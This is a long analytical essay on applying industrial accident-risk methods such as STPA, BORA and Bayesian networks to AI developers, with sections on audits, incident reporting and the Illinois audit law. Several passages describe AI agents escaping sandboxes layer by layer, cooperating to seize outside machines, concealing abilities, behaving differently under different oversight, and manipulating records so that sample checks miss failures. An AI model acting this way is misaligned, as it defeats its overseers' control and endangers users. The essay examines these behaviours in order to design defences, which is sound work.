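No company can fix 35 types of scenario at once, so it has to rank them. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer explains that industrial analysts often round probabilities to the nearest power of ten. This is enough to sort hundreds of risks and choose which to reduce first. Suppose two scenarios are equally harmful, and an analyst estimates their yearly probabilities at 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. Even if the first estimate is five times too high and the second five times too low, the first scenario is still four times as likely.

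The engineer also wants AI developers to state how much risk remains after their safeguards and to defend the figure. He concedes that traditional methods mostly fail for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people, so his case for using numbers is stronger when choosing safeguards today than when predicting those effects.

Putting numbers on a risk can also reveal a disagreement. Two managers may agree that "a shutdown order might come too late", though one thinks this would happen 1 time in 5 and the other 1 time in 500. They could settle it with 20 surprise drills. The chance that every order arrives in time is only 1 percent if the first manager is right, but 96 percent if the second is.

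### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow went further than Leveson, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are unavoidable in systems where parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and trouble spreads too quickly for anyone to stop it. An extra safeguard may not help, because it is one more part that can interact with the others. He concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, instead of trying to manage them better.

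A rival school studied "high reliability organisations", which do dangerous work with few accidents, and was more optimistic about what good organisation can achieve. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that participants in this debate use ambiguous concepts and confuse reliability with safety. A part that does the same dangerous thing every time is reliable but not safe.

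The Hugging Face breach fits Perrow's description in some ways. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart cooperated through a package server and gained control of Hugging Face's machines within hours. But OpenAI had weeks of warning, so this accident was probably avoidable.

An unavoidable accident can be frequent or rare. An accident with a 1 percent annual probability has a 63 percent chance of happening at least once in a century, while one with an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 1 percent chance. The decision to abandon a technology depends on this probability, as well as on the harm and the benefits, so Perrow's argument doesn't remove the need to estimate it.

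### What each method finds on the same system

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports a direct comparison, for an aircraft's wheel brakes, between STPA and the aviation industry's standard safety assessment, which includes fault trees and common cause analysis. STPA found hazards that the standard process had omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. This supports using STPA to search for hazards, but a single example can't separate the quality of the method from the skill of the analysts, or show which method better predicts how often accidents happen.

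For AI, Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier study in which STPA identified causes that unstructured analysis might miss, but they did not compare their own framework with other methods.

STPA also depends heavily on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts, working from the same documents, would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They also acknowledge that their use of a language model to generate scenarios can skew the results.

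Two independent teams could check how complete a control-structure analysis is. Suppose one finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40 percent. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are about 24 / 0.4 = 60 in total. The two lists together contain 42, so about 18 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious hazards.

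### From a control structure to a network

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) mentions earlier work that combines STPA with functional models of industrial processes. The control structure can supply the variables and arrows for a Bayesian network. An unsafe control action becomes a state of a decision variable, and its causal scenarios suggest that variable's parents. Hybrid Causal Logic could then link the network to a fault tree for the equipment.

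Take the shutdown order that comes too late. The control structure identifies two delays, one before an alert reaches a person and another before someone orders the shutdown. If harm is equally likely to begin in any minute that the agent keeps running, then

P(stopped in time) = e^(−(a + d) / h)

where a is the alert delay, d is the decision delay and h is the average time until harm begins. Suppose that alerts take 30 minutes, a committee takes two hours to decide, and h is one hour. Giving one person the authority to stop the agent cuts the decision to 10 minutes:

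| Change | Agents stopped in time |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8% |
| Instant alerts | 14% |
| One person can order a shutdown | 51% |
| Both | 85% |

Clear authority is better than instant alerts whatever the value of h, because it saves 110 minutes and instant alerts save only 30. The company can rank these two changes by timing its own procedures, without estimating any probabilities. It needs h and the frequency of dangerous behaviour to decide whether either change is worth its cost.

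A diagram of the organisation can also reveal a common cause. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a developer's internal policies affect the engineers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring. If staff gradually relax those policies to work faster, all four weaken together. A network should therefore have an arrow from policy upkeep to each of the four variables.

Some parts of a control structure need more work before they fit into a network. One example is the loop in which an agent writes code and tests that later agents and reviewers use as their standard of what is normal. To represent this loop, the analyst can give each month its own copy of the variables and draw arrows from one month's code to the next month's tests. The analyst must also estimate how often STPA's worst-case conditions occur instead of assuming them, which usually requires the developer's own records.

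## Which assumptions of the models hold for AI

Developers' own records could supply many of the missing numbers, but analysts also make assumptions before they collect any data. The industrial methods come from workplaces where equipment changes slowly, companies record their accidents and no valve looks for a way around a safeguard. They rely on six assumptions that may not hold for AI:

| Assumption | Models that depend on it most |
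| --- | --- |
| Analysts can measure an organisation's condition | BORA and Risk_OMT, through their grades from A to F |
| Past records give an average accident rate | BORA, the omega factor, the ferry network |
| Causes keep the same strength over time | WPAM, BORA and any network with fixed probability tables |
| Failures don't seek out weak points | Fault trees, event trees, the Swiss cheese model |
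| Effects found in one industry apply in another | Any AI model that borrows its numbers from nuclear or offshore work |
| The company is the right unit to model | WPAM, BORA and the nuclear training network |

### Measuring a developer's organisation

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies that 12 AI companies have published on managing catastrophic risks. On risk culture, eight companies got 10 percent or less. NVIDIA got 75 percent for commitments that include regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. Anthropic and xAI each got 50 percent, Anthropic for compulsory security training and xAI for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

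These scores rate documents, so a careful company with a short policy can score lower than a careless one with a long policy. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. The scores also don't measure whether a promised process is effective.

Across all 65 criteria, Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33 percent, compared with a median of 18 percent. An analyst who converted these scores into BORA grades would have expected fewer accidents than average at the two companies whose 2026 breaches are best documented. This is a good reason not to use the scores as grades, although it isn't a fair test of the scores, since both companies work with very capable models and searched their own records for incidents.

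Auditors with access to a company could observe much more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of audit:

| Level | Typical length | Evidence about the organisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, written statements, interviews with key staff |
| 2 | Months | Decision records, release checklists, escalation logs, past incidents, interviews across departments |
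| 3 | Several years | Any process or decision, internal messages about safety, an assessment of safety culture |
| 4 | Continuous | Unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 audits already practical and thought level 2 audits could be ready by the middle of the year, at $1 million or more each. Levels 3 and 4 still needed research. Level 2 would already be useful for a network, because an auditor could count from the escalation logs how often a serious alert led someone to stop a run. Auditors would fully assess safety culture only at level 3, and Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors rarely examine culture today.

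Decision records would also help auditors recognise when oversight is only nominal. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that an organisation can keep human reviewers but lose its ability to scrutinise an AI system, because the reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. The paper presents no new data on how common this is. An auditor could look for this problem by checking how long reviews take and how often reviewers reject anything.

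On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signing, requires auditors to assess a developer's internal controls, including whether it has given the senior staff responsible for safety enough power.

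Auditors must also check whether the developer complies with its own published policy, and a vague policy is easier to comply with. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI changed "would" to "may" in its commitments between February and August 2025.

The industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the bill's House sponsor replied that enough firms are capable of doing the audits. But two capable firms could disagree about the same company. The state could measure how often this happens by having two firms audit the same developer separately.

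Inaccurate grades tend to make the organisation look less important than it is. Suppose half of all developers have weak oversight, and that a serious accident in a given year has a probability of 0.10 with weak oversight and 0.01 with sound oversight. If auditors misjudge oversight 30 percent of the time, the developers they grade as weak have an average accident probability of

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.073

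and those they grade as sound have one of 0.037. Weak oversight then seems to double the risk, when it really increases it tenfold. Analysts should therefore treat grades as uncertain observations, as in Risk_OMT. Where they can, they should use counts of behaviour instead of scores for culture.

### Estimating a rate from few accidents

BORA can start from an industry average because gas leaks are fairly common, but there are few leading AI developers and they have had few comparable accidents. If five developers each went four years without a severe accident, those 20 company-years would be compatible with any yearly probability per developer from zero to about 14 percent, so the analyst would have to start with a wide range.

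AI-assisted crime is easier to start modelling because modellers can begin with attacks made without AI, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does. An agent that breaks out of its developer's test environment has no equivalent before AI, so modellers have no baseline rate to adjust for the effect of AI.

Reporting of AI incidents is also uneven. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and the OECD define incidents mainly by harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used system for this. Automatic monitoring doesn't make up for the lack of one. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and others, in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

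The Illinois law will help only a little. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, and the engrossed text requires the state to publish yearly summaries from 2029. But the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). It also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control, but the Hugging Face breach might not have qualified. The summaries will also be anonymous, so analysts won't be able to compare incidents at companies with strong and weak oversight.

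Missing reports make the estimated rate too low. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting. The estimate can also be too high after a company searches its old records, because the count jumps even if the risk hasn't changed. If analysts study only companies that had accidents, as in the Tempe case, they can't tell how much a weakness raises the risk.

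Near misses would provide more data. A developer that logs 100 of them in a year can estimate their rate to within about 20 percent, if they are independent and staff report them consistently. It still needs the probability that a near miss becomes an accident. Experiments such as Anthropic's replays can help estimate this.

Analysts can rank safeguards without knowing the base rate, just as they can rank the two ways of speeding up a shutdown. They need the base rate only to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

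### Relations that change within months

An analyst can combine several years of leak records if the platform's equipment and procedures stay much the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding at an AI developer can become misleading within days or weeks. Engineers may give a model a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. Each of these changes can affect the chance of harm even if the original model stays the same.

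Policies also change. In February 2026, after Stelling and colleagues had finished their scoring, Anthropic published a new version of its safety policy that dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic explained its reasons publicly. Its score of 34 percent applies to the old version.

Old data can hide a sharp change. Suppose a monitor missed 2 of 100 staged attacks by last year's model and 5 of 20 by this year's. An analyst who pools the tests gets a miss rate of 7/120, or 6 percent. One who counts each old test as a tenth of a new one gets

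(0.2 + 5) / (10 + 20) = 0.17

Giving the old tests a tenth of the weight is a judgement, but so is giving them full weight, which is a poor choice when the results differ this much. Old data will usually make barriers look too reliable as models become more capable, but it can make them look too weak after a developer improves its safeguards.

The remedy is to re-estimate the risk whenever something important changes. *agent-risk* (2026) proposes a method for assessing each change to an AI agent. The analyst calculates the risk under every model that fits the existing records, which gives a range if the records don't determine a single value. The method can also represent reviewers' workload, which is partly an organisational factor. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes continual re-estimation, but it treats datasets, hardware and models as the direct sources of risk and includes human supervision only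 indirectly. Its developers haven't yet tested it on large AI systems.

Some probabilities in a network need updating more often than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest assessing governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring settings continuously. The probability of weak oversight could therefore be kept for a year unless the organisation restructures, while the tables for the AI model's behaviour and the barriers would need updating at every release.

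### Agents that search for the gap

A capable AI agent may try one route after another until it finds a gap in an organisation's safeguards, which a physical hazard such as a corroded pipe cannot do. Older methods assume that analysts can identify most failures in advance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that this assumption is a poor fit for AI systems in open-ended settings. Cybersecurity models do include an adversary, but the paper notes that they were designed for fairly stable human threats.

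A persistent agent can get through several barriers one at a time, which undermines the usual reason for having them, that they are unlikely to all fail at once. Suppose a sandbox has two layers, and each attempt to get through a layer has a 1 percent chance of success. If both layers had to fail by chance at the same moment, a breach would take 10,000 attempts on average. But an agent that gets through the first layer and keeps its access can then work on the second, so it needs an average of 100 attempts for each layer, or 200 in total.

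Detection makes the layers useful again. If each failed attempt has a 5 percent chance of leading staff to stop the run, the agent gets through one layer before they do so with probability

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.17

and through both with probability 0.028. If staff ignore half the alerts that they would otherwise have acted on, the probability of getting through both rises to 0.083, about three times as high. The organisation's response to alerts therefore matters more against a persistent agent than against a random fault, which doesn't try again.

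A barrier's failure rate also depends on which model it has to contain, and models differed widely when Anthropic replicated its faulty tests. A rate measured with one model is a poor predictor of the rate with the next, so developers should test barriers against each new model and give the model many attempts.

Even those tests may make a barrier look stronger than it is. Stelling and colleagues mention that models might conceal dangerous abilities, and Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a model that complies under one form of oversight may not comply under another. Analysts should allow for a higher failure rate in real use than in tests.

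An agent could also interfere with the check. In their bomb-threat case, Barrett and colleagues imagine a system that wrongly decides a certain group is harmless, stops flagging the group's conversations, and manipulates information so that sample checks don't reveal this. If the system had missed 60 threats, staff who checked a random 5 percent of conversations would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, but that chance might be close to zero if the system could alter what they saw. Staff should therefore draw the sample from records that the system can't edit.

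### Borrowing from nuclear and offshore work

At the National Academies' workshop, Mark Peters of the research organisation Battelle suggested adapting nuclear safety frameworks to AI. Missy Cummings of George Mason University warned against assuming that a system developed for one context will work in another. Her example was Cruise's self-driving cars, which moved into San Francisco without enough training on articulated buses. Her warning was about AI systems, but it also applies to risk models.

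Management practices probably transfer better than numbers do. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion. It would score 75 percent on risk governance, which includes audits and risk officers, compared with a median of 20 percent, but only 39 percent on risk analysis, compared with a median of 17 percent. They suggest that good governance practices already exist in banking, aviation and nuclear power but few AI companies adopt them, while some methods needed to analyse AI risk may not exist yet.

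The AI cases support applying the models' general pattern to AI, because schedule pressure, unheeded warnings and a single weakness that defeats several barriers all appeared at AI companies. They do not show that weak oversight changes accident risk by the same amount as on an oil platform. Even in industry, safety-climate surveys predicted incidents only weakly.

Estimates borrowed from other industries may well understate the harm that a badly run AI organisation can do. In one BORA example, the worst practice in the industry multiplies the probability of an error by five. A poorly run offshore platform affects mainly its own equipment, but one wrong setting at an AI developer, such as the one that switched off Anthropic's filters, can affect thousands of users at once. Analysts should therefore give a borrowed effect a wide range that allows for it being much larger in AI.

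They can then check whether the uncertainty matters. Suppose a developer with weak oversight expects to lose $1 million a year to accidents, and better oversight would cost $200,000. If better oversight divides the risk by k, the yearly saving is

$1 million × (1 − 1/k)

which exceeds the cost when k is above 1.25. An analyst who borrows a factor of 3 from offshore work doesn't need it to be accurate, only to be confident that the true factor is above 1.25.

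A developer could also measure the effect of a second reviewer directly, which would be far faster than waiting for enough real accidents. It could plant a harmless mistake in the set-up of each test campaign, randomly assign one or two reviewers to each, and count how many mistakes they find. If one reviewer finds 60 percent of the mistakes and two find 80 percent, about 80 campaigns in each group would give the developer an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

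### Risks from outside the company

Most of the industrial models cover one plant or platform, though the ferry network is broader. Models for AI need similar breadth, because one contractor's faulty set-up affected four developers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company instead of a single AI model, since a well-protected public product may distract from a riskier internal one. But even a whole-company audit can miss warning signs outside the company. Sidhu and colleagues point out that these may be spread across partners, cloud providers and the companies that build products on an AI model, so nobody sees all of them.

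Models that treat developers as independent underestimate the chance of simultaneous accidents. Suppose each of four developers has a 1 percent chance per year of an accident caused by a contractor. If they use different contractors and the faults are independent, the chance that all four have an accident in the same year is 1 in 100 million. If they share one contractor whose faults always affect all four, the chance is 1 in 100. The average number of accidents is the same in both cases, but an insurer or regulator would need to prepare very differently for each case.

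A developer's accident risk also depends on its rivals. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk of their AI models relative to competitors' models. Meta, for instance, commits to stopping development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Relative standards can loosen without any company breaking its rules. If each new release may be 10 percent riskier than the riskiest model already available, the permitted risk nearly doubles after seven releases. An accident-risk model that covers only one company and assumes a fixed standard would miss this increase.

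Regulators could push in the other direction, but the effect is hard to estimate. CBS News reports that the Illinois attorney general will be able to seek up to $3 million per violation. The strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.6 percent of such a company's yearly revenue. Publishing the audits may influence companies more than the fines. The Illinois law also leaves gaps, because auditors will look at how a large developer manages its contractors, but a small contractor won't need its own audit.

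An analyst can add contractors, rivals and regulators to the network as parents of the developer's own variables. Without good evidence for the probabilities, the analyst can compare safeguards under scenarios such as strong and weak competition. Suppose a second reviewer prevents 50 percent of accidents when competition is weak but only 10 percent when it is strong, because managers overrule both reviewers to meet the release date. An automatic block that prevents 30 percent in either case would be the better choice only under strong competition. The developer would need to find out how often its managers overrule reviewers before choosing between the two safeguards.
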